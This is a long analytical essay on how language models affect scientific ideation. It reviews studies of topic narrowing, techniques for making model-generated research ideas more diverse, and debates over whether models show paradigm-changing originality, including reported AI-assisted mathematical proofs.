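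In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a free ChatGPT plan for academic researchers and found that 68 percent of the scientists had used the model to explore or refine research ideas. OpenAI published the report in November, and its three authors work for the company as employees or contractors or list it as an affiliation.

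That figure includes anyone who sent at least three such messages, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. It also breaks down the messages about ideas:

| What the scientist asked for | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Improve an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | 35% |
| Propose research questions | 23% |
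| Unclear | 6% |

In most of these messages, the scientist supplied the starting point. This should limit how much the model narrows the choice of topic, although its advice could still push different projects towards similar methods. The 23 percent matter more than their share suggests, because a proposed question can determine months of work. Liao and colleagues also found that scientists often ask the model what to investigate when they are exploring new directions, which is when a narrow range of ideas would do the most harm.

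The sample isn't typical of scientists, because the participants had applied for free access to ChatGPT and were probably keener on it than most. Software sorted the messages and nobody on the team read them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant that no person checked the categories. 许 (2026) notes in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that the study also hasn't been peer reviewed.

The messages can't show whether science is becoming narrower. The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik told *Nature* that using AI for new ideas risks concentrating research on the same popular topics. Her worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction. Liao describes the effect on ideas as an open question, since nobody knows how many of the model's suggestions end up in papers.

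Half of model ideas connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1 percent of human ideas. If a quarter of a field's projects took their ideas directly from models and the rest kept the human share, the field's overall share would be 0.75 × 12.1 + 0.25 × 50, or about 22 percent, nearly twice the human share. The real effect is probably smaller, because scientists reject or change many of the models' suggestions.

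### What the *Nature* paper on narrowing covers

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024), which *Nature* published in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75 percent) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

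To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned papers into embeddings and estimated the "diameter" of the space that a sample of them covers. The diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which Hao and colleagues interpret as many people working around a popular result without building on each other's work. Individual scientists had little reason to stop using AI, since those who used it published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

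In the study by Hao and colleagues, "AI" mostly means tools other than chatbots, although the findings are often taken as evidence about chatbots. Zhao (2026) points out in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* that the study includes any type of AI, back to early machine learning. Common examples are support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that recognise images. Scientists use these tools to analyse data after choosing a question. The study also covers the period since 2023, when language models became widespread, but Hao and colleagues call those results preliminary.

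The method also can't detect when researchers get their ideas from AI, which is the use most relevant to ideation. A biologist who gets a project idea from ChatGPT and carries it out with ordinary laboratory methods would probably not mention AI in the abstract, so the study would count the paper as one without AI. If such projects are becoming more alike, the narrowing would appear in the comparison group.

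Hao and colleagues suggest that papers that use AI cluster where data is plentiful because AI methods need it. A chatbot needs no dataset to propose a study, so there is no particular reason to expect its ideas to follow the same pattern, though it may propose popular topics more often because its training data covers them more.

The 4.63 percent figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. A small group of similar papers doesn't make the rest of the literature less varied. Science would become narrower only if the people who wrote those papers would otherwise have worked on a wider range of topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. By contrast, they also found that an AI paper and the papers that cite it together cover a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than their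 non-AI equivalents.

A direct test would have to track what scientists work on before and after they start asking a model for ideas. OpenAI's programme could provide one. 智东西 reports that the company planned to give free access to the first 50,000 eligible applicants in its next round. People who applied just before the places ran out should be similar to those who applied just after, including in their interest in AI. If the first group's later papers covered a narrower range of topics than the second group's, access to the model would be a likely cause. The difference would probably understate the effect, because people who missed out could pay for ChatGPT or use another company's model.

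## Making a model's ideas more varied

If many scientists take ideas from the same few models, the range of research could narrow, and getting those models to propose more varied ideas would limit this. Techniques for doing so range from changing one setting to organising discussions between copies of a model. Most raise diversity scores, but researchers have tested only some of them on research ideas, and a higher score doesn't always mean that the ideas propose a wider range of research methods.

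### Temperature and a one-sentence request

The easiest option is to raise the temperature. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to total 100 percent. At a temperature of 2, this means taking square roots, which would exactly reverse the squaring of shares in the earlier example of post-training.

However, models pick one word at a time rather than a whole idea in one step, so a high temperature also makes odd words more likely in the middle of a sentence. Suppose one word in 1,000 is wrong at a normal temperature and one in 100 at a high one. The chance of at least one wrong word in a 200-word idea then rises from 18 to 87 percent. These errors limit how high the temperature can go, and raising it within the normal range had only a modest effect on GPT-4o's product ideas.

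Another option that takes little extra compute is to add a sentence to the prompt. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, asked three models for short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 separate answers to each prompt. The basic prompt already asked for something novel. Asking the model to make its answer "stand out from other responses that might be generated for this same task" increased the average pairwise distance between answers by 0.04 to 0.06. Automatic quality scores also went up, and the models used about 10 percent more tokens. The gain is small but takes few extra tokens, so more elaborate methods should have to improve on it.

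### Showing the model earlier ideas

The Stanford prompt already listed earlier ideas to avoid. Few of the results were distinct, so the list didn't prevent repetition, though it may have reduced it.

It seems to matter which earlier ideas the model sees. Ibrahim and colleagues generated a first round of answers, then asked for new ones that differed from the examples in the prompt. Every prompt contained the same three examples in one version, and a different small group in another.

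Giving each request different examples to avoid worked much better than giving every request the same three. The team grouped all the answers into regions of similar meaning and measured how evenly each set covered them. With different examples, about seven answers covered the regions as evenly as 150 answers to the basic prompt. With the same three examples, it took about 24. When every request avoids the same answers, the model probably gives the same next most obvious answer each time. Using different examples requires an extra round of answers, which helped raise GPT-5.4's token use to 3.7 times that of the basic prompt.

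### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed asking a model for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same joke about a mug each time, but it gave five different jokes when asked for five at once with their probabilities.

Their explanation starts with human raters' preference for typical text. Among equally good answers, training on such ratings raises each answer's share to this power:

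1 + α ÷ β

where α is the strength of the raters' preference and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier version. If the two are equal, the power is 2, as in the squaring example. A request for one joke then produces the most typical joke. But a typical response to a request for a range of jokes is itself varied, so the same training does less damage.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as asking for one answer at a time, and that human ratings were 25.7 percent higher. More capable models benefited more. The tests covered poems, jokes, stories, simulated conversations, open-ended questions and synthetic training data, but not research proposals.

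Part of the gain may come just from asking for a list. GPT-4o's product ideas were about 1.5 times as diverse in long lists as in separate sessions, even when the prompts didn't ask for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers with the simpler prompt and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, a small model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 percent.

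The probabilities themselves don't seem to have caused that gap. A version of the verbalized-sampling setup without them covered 76.3 percent for GPT-4o, so the rest of the prompt mattered more. Answering simple questions with a fixed set of answers is also very different from generating research ideas. Any test of the method should compare it with an ordinary list of the same length.

### Different papers and planned searches

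Giving the model different papers to read is one of the few methods that have been tested directly on research ideas. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, ideas generated from the same eight papers were more alike than ideas generated without reading, but the pooled ideas from different selections of papers were usually more diverse. It therefore makes sense to change the papers between requests instead of generating many ideas from one good reading list.

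*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Nova, a 2024 system that starts from seed papers and repeatedly plans and searches for further knowledge to make its ideas more novel and diverse. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes the result as a tree of ideas. A tree keeps several lines of development open, whereas a system that revises a single idea replaces the old version each time.

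Giving a model more to read may make its subjects more varied but not its approaches. In *Measuring the Gap*, models that received fuller summaries of papers still mostly proposed connecting separate lines of work.

### A procedure that plans the directions first

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a method in which the model first lists broad directions and then generates ideas within each one. The method needs no earlier examples, and the requests can all run at the same time. The version below adapts it to research ideas, with an invented example about getting models to state their confidence correctly.

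1. Write a prompt that asks for one research idea in a fixed template.
2. Set the temperature to 0 and ask the model for exactly five directions that later ideas could take. Require each to differ in content, not style, and to leave room for many ideas without naming a specific one. Ask for a name, a short description and a one-line instruction for each. For the example, the directions might be comparing repeated answers, reading signals inside the model, training on past mistakes, splitting up the question, and asking the user for missing information.
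3. Read the directions and replace any that would lead to the same kind of method as another. (The original study left this to the model, but two research directions can easily sound different and lead to the same experiment.)
4. Set the temperature to 1 and start a new session for each idea. Include the prompt from step 1, one direction with its instruction, and the request to stand out from other possible responses. Rotate the directions so that each gets the same number of ideas. The study used 30 per direction, for a total of 150.
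5. Generate a control set of the same size with the same model, template and temperature, but without the directions or the request to stand out.
6. Compare the sets on diversity and quality, and include the planning step when you count the tokens.

The table shows how much each method increased the average pairwise distance over the basic prompt.

| Model | Request to stand out | Request plus planned directions | Request plus earlier answers from different small groups |
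|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Planning matched or beat showing earlier answers, and for GPT-5.4 it used only 1.6 times as many tokens as the basic prompt.

But average pairwise distance overstates the variety this method produces. Suppose the five directions have nothing in common and the model repeats one idea 30 times in each. Of the 11,175 pairs, 9,000 come from different directions and have a distance of 1, so the average is 0.81, although the set contains only five distinct ideas. The distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour would be 0, which would reveal the repetition. On that measure, the methods that showed the model earlier answers had the largest gains in the study. A research team should report both distances, or count the distinct ideas within each direction.

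### Ideas for particular researchers

Another option is to spread ideas across the people who receive them. Xu and colleagues built a system called DivAlign and tested it on research directions for 95 AI researchers. A model summarises each researcher's publications, proposes five directions, and scores how well each fits the researcher. The fit score averages ratings of whether the researcher could carry out the work, could judge the relevant literature, and would learn something new.

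The system then picks one direction per researcher, each time choosing the candidate with the highest value of:

fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already chosen

For example, a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.75 scores 0.65. One with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.69, so the system picks it despite the slightly worse fit.

This rule reduced the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour to 0.608, from 0.663 when each researcher simply got the best-fitting direction. The average fit hardly changed (0.774 to 0.773). More detailed profiles alone did not help. With one direction per researcher, the nearest-neighbour similarity was 0.704 with brief profiles and 0.706 with detailed ones. When the system chose by fit alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced directions that were more similar to each other than those from Claude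 Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

The stable fit score is only limited reassurance, because the score is a poor guide to which direction suits a researcher best. When Sonnet rescored Haiku's candidates, the two models picked the same best direction for only 30.5 percent of researchers, compared with the 20 percent expected from random choices among five. The score does distinguish directions written for a researcher from those written for other people, so it can probably rule out a bad match.

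The evaluation is also somewhat circular, since the system used the same embedding model to avoid similar directions and to measure its success. A blind comparison gives more independent support: 16 researchers preferred DivAlign's sets more often for range, distinctness and quality. However, the alternative was a simple system that generated one direction from a brief profile, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the selection rule.

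### Discussions between agents

Discussion between several agents can make the results more alike, even though it seems a natural way to get more perspectives. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In most experiments, every agent ran on DeepSeek-V3 with a different persona (a role described in the prompt). The agents discussed a topic over several rounds and then produced one proposal.

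Groups of junior researchers without a leader produced the most diverse proposals, with a Vendi score of 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields produced the least diverse, with a score of 4.65. The experts' proposals scored higher on quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, although DeepSeek-V3 itself gave the quality scores.

The team found that senior personas produced more diverse proposals than junior ones in discussions without a hierarchy, so junior personas are not always better. Hierarchy or fixed expert roles apparently caused much of the loss of diversity. Agents tend to agree with an authority, and experts from different fields may settle on a general statement that all can accept.

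Adding agents barely increased the variety of ideas. Chen and colleagues report that the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, which implies total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3.

Discussions started with the most diverse ideas when each agent wrote down its own before seeing the others'. Splitting the agents into subgroups kept them criticising one another's ideas for longer. But subgroups reduced diversity in a test with o1-mini, a reasoning model. That test also used different personas, so the model may not be the reason for the different result. GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in a narrow range however the agents were arranged.

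Within a single discussion, the ideas became more spread out over the rounds, but the final proposals from separate discussions could still be very similar. A developer who looked only within one discussion would think that the method worked.

### More novel ideas that are still alike

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested 25 prompts on five models. Many applied methods that people use to escape familiar solutions, such as brainstorming or working through a checklist of ways to change a product. The tasks were 81 design briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures, with variations such as adding an unexpected adjective.

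Short prompts that asked for "wild" ideas or ideas outside the usual categories did best on novelty, along with one version of brainstorming. The study measured an idea's novelty as its distance from the closest idea the same model gave to a plain prompt. More complicated methods often did little better than the plain prompts. The main text describes all the method-based prompts as significantly better than the plain ones, but the appendix reports limited or no significant gains for several of them.

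Even with the better prompts, different models' answers stayed similar to one another and relied heavily on digital technology. Ideas can be novel without being diverse, because novelty compares an idea with the usual answers, while diversity compares the new ideas with one another. If every model responds to "be wild" by adding a swarm of drones, each idea is far from the usual answers but close to the other models' ideas. Within single lists, surprising adjectives similarly increased novelty but reduced diversity.

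The study by Carichon and colleagues shows that a higher novelty score is poor evidence of a wider range of ideas. It doesn't show that models' answers are more alike than people's would be, because answers to the same brief always have something in common and the study had no human answers for comparison.

### Checking that a gain is real

A method can increase diversity by producing nonsense, so a study has to measure quality too. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that most evaluations of language models measure only one or the other. A useful way to combine them is to count the distinct ideas that meet a minimum standard of quality. If one method produces 40 distinct ideas, 10 of them usable, and another produces 25, 15 of them usable, the second is more helpful to a researcher despite its lower diversity.

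The standard should come from experts who rate random samples of both sets without knowing which set each sample came from. Automatic scores are convenient but limited. Ibrahim and colleagues scored slogans by how rarely the slogans reused phrases. Because that score partly measures variety again, they repeated the analysis with a model's ratings and without the slogans, and the main results held. Judging a proposal by its text alone also has limits. In a blind study by Li and Chen, a judge that read only the text preferred an untested rewrite to the version the researchers had carried out in 10 of 26 pairs of ideas.

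Repeating the measurement with a second embedding model shows whether the gain depends on the first one's quirks. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with two more models and got similar results. The check is most important when a system uses embeddings to choose its ideas, as DivAlign does, because it can then improve its score by exploiting errors in the embedding model.

Two embedding models can still make the same mistake, so people should also sort a sample of the ideas. One way is to mix 40 ideas from each set, hide which set each came from, and ask experts to group those that propose essentially the same method. The set whose ideas fall into more groups is more diverse. In a simpler test by Chen and colleagues, five experts judged which of two sets was more diverse, and the Vendi score agreed with them 87 percent of the time. That supports using the score to compare similar sets of proposals,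 but it doesn't show that the score counts methods correctly.

The most likely false gain in diversity is a change of wording. A linguist persona might call the invented Echo Check method "translation mirroring" and a physicist persona might call it "semantic reflection", but the method would be the same. Reducing each proposal to a plain description of its operations, as for a literature search, before measuring diversity would show whether the gain remains. Sorting the ideas by kind, as in *Measuring the Gap*, would also show whether they still mostly combine existing work.

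The table shows what kinds of ideas researchers have used to test each method.

| Method | Ideas tested |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Student products |
| Request to stand out | Stories, everyday uses, slogans |
| Different earlier answers | Stories, everyday uses, slogans |
| Several answers with probabilities | Creative writing, conversations, questions, training data |
| Different source papers | Research ideas |
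| Planned literature search | Research ideas |
| Planned directions | Stories, everyday uses, slogans |
| Selection for particular researchers | Research directions |
| Discussions between agents | Research proposals |
| Prompts based on creativity methods | Products, services, strategies, procedures |

None of these tests involved carrying out the research ideas. Si and colleagues came closest when they trained a model on the results of its ideas and briefly tried penalising similar ones, without clear gains. A proper test would carry out equally sized random samples of ideas from an ordinary set and a more varied one, then compare the best result and the number of different methods that worked, rather than average success.

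## Judging claims about paradigm-changing originality

*Paradigm-level originality* changes a field's problems, methods or standards. Some people expect language models to produce ideas this original, and others think they never will. The rating studies offer little evidence either way, because they used narrow tasks, relied on present-day reviewers and covered too few ideas.

### Kuhn and Boden

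This use of "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of past achievements that show them which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Most of their work is *normal science*, which he compared to solving puzzles because the paradigm supplies the rules and a reason to expect an answer. Results that don't fit may pile up until the field loses confidence in its paradigm and adopts a new one, which Kuhn called a *scientific revolution*. For example, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could improve their predictions by adding more circles to a planet's path. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre instead, which eventually changed what astronomers had to explain.

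Kuhn also thought that a revolution changes the standards for judging solutions, so supporters of the old and new paradigms can't settle their disagreement by rules that both accept. If he was right, reviewers can't reliably recognise a revolutionary idea from a proposal alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it, because whether the idea is revolutionary depends partly on what the field does next.

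In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of producing new ideas: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing "conceptual space" (a style of thinking with its own rules), and transforming that space by changing a rule. Non-Euclidean geometry is a common example of transformation, because mathematicians developed it by dropping Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. The invented Echo Check proposal, which translates a question and compares the answers to the original and the translation, could lead to ideas of all three kinds.

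| Kind of creativity | A follow-up to Echo Check |
|---|---|
| Combining | Join Echo Check with a method that searches documents |
| Exploring | Try more languages, or another way to compare the answers |
| Transforming | Stop asking the model to state facts, and have it only point to passages that people wrote |

Reviewers in the rating studies can probably recognize new combinations and explorations, because they only have to compare them with existing methods. A transforming idea could also get a high novelty score, but so could one that is merely odd. The Stanford form had no question about whether an idea would change what the field works on.

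Boden's categories don't match Kuhn's exactly. An ordinary experiment can produce the result that starts a revolution, and a field may ignore an idea that changes every rule.

Carichon and colleagues report a stronger claim by Franceschelli and Musolesi, that language models recombine and extend what they know but can't redefine the space of possible ideas, because training makes them depend on patterns in existing data. This dependence plausibly explains why models have habits, but it doesn't show that they can't break a rule. People also learn their field from existing work, and a model can easily write "suppose we drop this assumption" about any assumption in a textbook. The hard part is knowing which assumption to drop, and only experiments can show how well models do that.

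### Tasks that leave out new problems

The Stanford result is arguably weak evidence about revolutionary ideas, because the study's design excluded them. Si and colleagues set the topics themselves and accepted only new prompting methods that an experiment could test. A proposal that the field should stop measuring factuality, or define it differently, would not have fitted the template.

This is an equally strong objection to using the study as evidence that models can transform a field or that they can't, since nobody asked the models to. The human writers worked under the same rules, so the comparison doesn't show whether models or people would do better without those rules.

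The argument applies less to some other studies. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared research questions, and the agents in the alphaXiv project chose their own hypotheses within broad themes. Human work did better on originality in both studies. But the human questions came from highly cited papers, and the themes came from people, so neither study tested whether a model can find a new problem on its own.

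### How reviewers treat very novel work

Another argument is that reviewers apply their field's present standards, so they may mark down ideas that would change those standards. The best evidence comes from a grant competition at a leading research university, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016). The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to medical research proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores.

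Random assignment makes it unlikely that the novel proposals went to harsher reviewers. It doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, though, because very novel projects may fail more often.

In the Stanford study, novelty and the overall score rose together, but this doesn't rule out a penalty for ideas that are far from existing work. The Stanford reviewers scored novelty themselves, and a reviewer who likes an idea may give it high marks for everything, including novelty. Boudreau and colleagues instead calculated novelty from the combinations of keywords that described each proposal.

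Recognition of novel work can also come late. For *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied research articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant fields. Highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the 1 percent most cited over the first few years, but more likely in the long run. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected.

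Reviewers in the Stanford execution study saw each project soon after it was finished, so the study couldn't have detected an idea that takes ten years to catch on. This is a reason to treat the final scores with caution, but not to assume that any particular low-scoring idea will become important, since most proposals that reviewers dislike never do. A bias against very novel work would also affect the human ideas, so it could change the comparison only if one side had more such work.

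### What 49 ideas can show about rare ones

The studies mostly compare averages, but a field changes because of a few exceptional ideas. Even if reviewers judged every idea perfectly, one source could have the higher average while the other produced the only idea that changed the field.

Suppose that none of the 49 AI ideas in the Stanford study's automatically ranked set would change a field. (Nobody has established this, but it is a reasonable guess.) If each idea independently has a chance p of doing so, the probability of seeing none is:

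(1 − p)⁴⁹

At p = 0.06, the chance of 49 failures in a row is about 0.05. By the usual 5 percent standard, 49 failures therefore rule out true rates above about 6 percent, but not lower ones. A rate of 6 percent would be astonishing, since it means one field-changing idea in every 17. The same calculation applies to the 49 human ideas, so the study couldn't have distinguished ordinary researchers from geniuses on this point.

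As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row rule out success rates above roughly 3 ÷ n, so a team would need about 3,000 failures to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. At the Stanford rate of $25 per review, reviewing each idea twice would cost $150,000, and the money would be wasted if the reviewers couldn't recognise an exceptional idea.

The number of distinct ideas matters for the same reason. If each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceptional, the chance that a set of n contains at least one is:

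1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Distinct ideas | Chance of at least one exceptional idea |
|---|---|
| 49 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 4,000 | 98% |

The Stanford system wrote 4,000 seed ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. If one distinct idea in 1,000 is exceptional, the chance that the 200 include at least one is less than one in five. Counting all 4,000 seeds as distinct would make success seem almost certain. The system also has to find the exceptional idea. It sent reviewers an average of seven automatically ranked ideas per topic. If its ranking is no better than chance at spotting exceptional ideas, the probability that the seven include one is 0.7 percent.

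The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the formula assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently, which ideas from one model probably don't. Suppose the model's usual recipe has a 10 percent chance of suiting a topic. If it does, 1 idea in 100 is exceptional, and otherwise none are. The average chance per idea is still 1 in 1,000, but 200 ideas now give a 9 percent chance of at least one exceptional idea, and 4,000 give only 10 percent. A second recipe would therefore help more than thousands of extra ideas from the first.

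### The case for the models

These limits are reasons to withhold judgement about whether models are original. It would be unfair to fail a model for not producing revolutionary ideas, since almost every published paper would fail the same test. Kuhn thought that most scientists spend nearly all of their careers on normal science.

A fair comparison would have to measure how often people and models produce exceptional ideas, which is impractical with ratings. Suppose that one in 1,000 ideas from people is exceptional, compared with one in 2,000 from a model. A study would need to rate about 47,000 ideas from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference.

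Chen and colleagues found in *Measuring the Gap* that the models favor ideas that connect existing work, but such ideas aren't necessarily minor. Descartes joined algebra to geometry, and Maxwell brought electricity, magnetism and light into one theory. Among articles published in 2001, those with unusual combinations of references were the most likely to be highly cited in the long run. Most of the models' combinations in *Measuring the Gap* also did not look superficial. GPT-5.4-mini, which labelled the ideas, flagged between 0.1 and 1.2 percent of them as superficial for seven of the nine models, and 13.7 and 20.6 percent for the other two, both versions of Qwen3.

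That is a model's assessment of short texts, so it is weak support. The models in that study also started from closely related papers, whereas Descartes and Maxwell connected subjects that people had treated separately, so the study can't show whether models would find an important connection between distant subjects.

### Solved problems in mathematics

The best evidence for the models' originality comes from mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the fairly well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Two much bigger claims followed, both about Millennium Prize Problems, the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

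In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time when an outside force drives the fluid. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company had run an unreleased model on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, using up to 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours.

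In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument.

A day later, a joint statement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after four checks:

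1. Experts in number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

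The third check matters because a program can prove a statement that differs slightly from the real problem. An error is now very unlikely after so many independent checks, but the other claims are less settled.

| Claim | Checks so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude | Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof | What the new ideas are, if any |
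| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, OpenAI | OpenAI published a Lean proof, and mathematicians believe the result is correct | What mathematicians can learn from it |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster with AI | None from outside the team in the first days | Whether it is correct |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alessandro Maria Masullo without AI | Mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft | Whether it is correct |

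The third row follows Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not yet decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof. That delay isn't evidence against the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* explains that the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

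### Solving a problem and posing one

These results make it hard to argue that models can only produce minor variations. But in each case, people had posed the problem long before and agreed on what would count as a solution. Lean also makes good ideas much easier to recognise, because a system can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that pass. Someone who poses a new problem has no such check, because no program can confirm that the problem is worth a decade of other people's work.

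In Kuhn's terms, a posed problem with agreed rules is a puzzle, and solving even the most famous one is normal science. The Riemann hypothesis may be an exception. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. If he was right, any proof contains something that could transform other parts of mathematics.

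Nobody knows yet whether the Riemann proof shows paradigm-changing originality. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares the approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. But Zador says he is not a mathematician, and his automatic analysis measures how widely a proof's steps spread across fields, not how novel they are. A proof could stay within one field and still introduce a powerful new idea. The view in *Understanding AI* that it is too early to judge seems safer.

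Mathematicians could settle this by extracting ideas from the proof and using them elsewhere. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that this may be slow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several mathematicians who found the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from, although one expected it to help the field after serious rewriting.

It is also unclear how much of the originality comes from the models. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then went well beyond him, doing much of the difficult mathematics and supplying key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand.

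The Navier–Stokes case is more disputed. Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Mathematicians had also expected this to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. These facts make the proof weaker evidence that a model found a direction nobody else was pursuing, though they don't affect whether the proof is correct.

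In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that producing mathematics may stop being a bottleneck if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs. Choosing what to prove would then become a larger part of a mathematician's contribution, and there is less evidence about models' ability to do this than about their ability to do the other parts.

### Models that haven't read the answer

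A cleaner test of paradigm-level originality would be to train a model only on texts from before a revolutionary discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. For example, Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, so a model trained only on texts through 1912 would have to find the theory without having read it.

Several suitable models exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists Ranke-4B (a group of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946) and TypewriterLM, which learned from English texts published before 1913. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024 and could be used for more recent discoveries. The historical models are small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they learned from 54 to 80 billion tokens, while leading models learn from trillions. If one of the historical models failed to find general relativity, its limited overall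 ability would be enough to explain the failure. A success would be much more informative, provided that nothing from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data.

The published results mostly concern such leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff are a sign of leakage. But a model that can't recall earlier events would also fail on later ones, so a low score on later events is evidence against leakage only if the model does well on the period it was supposed to learn.

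A stated cutoff date can also mislead in the other direction. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measures a classical Chinese model's surprisal on histories of each year, using books compiled after 1840. Surprisal rises gradually from before 1840, rather than jumping at that year as it would with a clean cutoff, because the court chronicles that make up much of the later training text end in 1820. Some models without that cutoff also showed a rise, so the rise alone can't confirm the date.

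An error of a year or two in the training data's cutoff could decide the result. Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a preliminary version of general relativity in 1913, and a model that had read it would have a large head start. The questions can also reveal the answer. A researcher who asks the model to suppose that gravity and acceleration are equivalent has already supplied one of Einstein's main steps.

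A less expensive method is to use a current model and stop it from searching for later papers, though it may still remember them from training. *IdeaScientist* checked for this by giving five models the titles of ten later papers each and asking what the papers contained. It still describes its results as performance under a controlled search cutoff, not as proof that the models were unaware of those papers.

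### Predicting which questions will matter

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) comes closer to testing whether software can pose research problems. In a pilot study in astronomy, several systems wrote questions based on literature published up to a cutoff date, and the researchers checked how later papers addressed them.

At every cutoff, later papers engaged with 92 to 98 percent of the questions that one system, based on GPT-4.1, wrote. This is little evidence of foresight, because the questions scored only about 1.1 out of 3 for specificity, and later papers are likely to engage with a broad question about an active topic.

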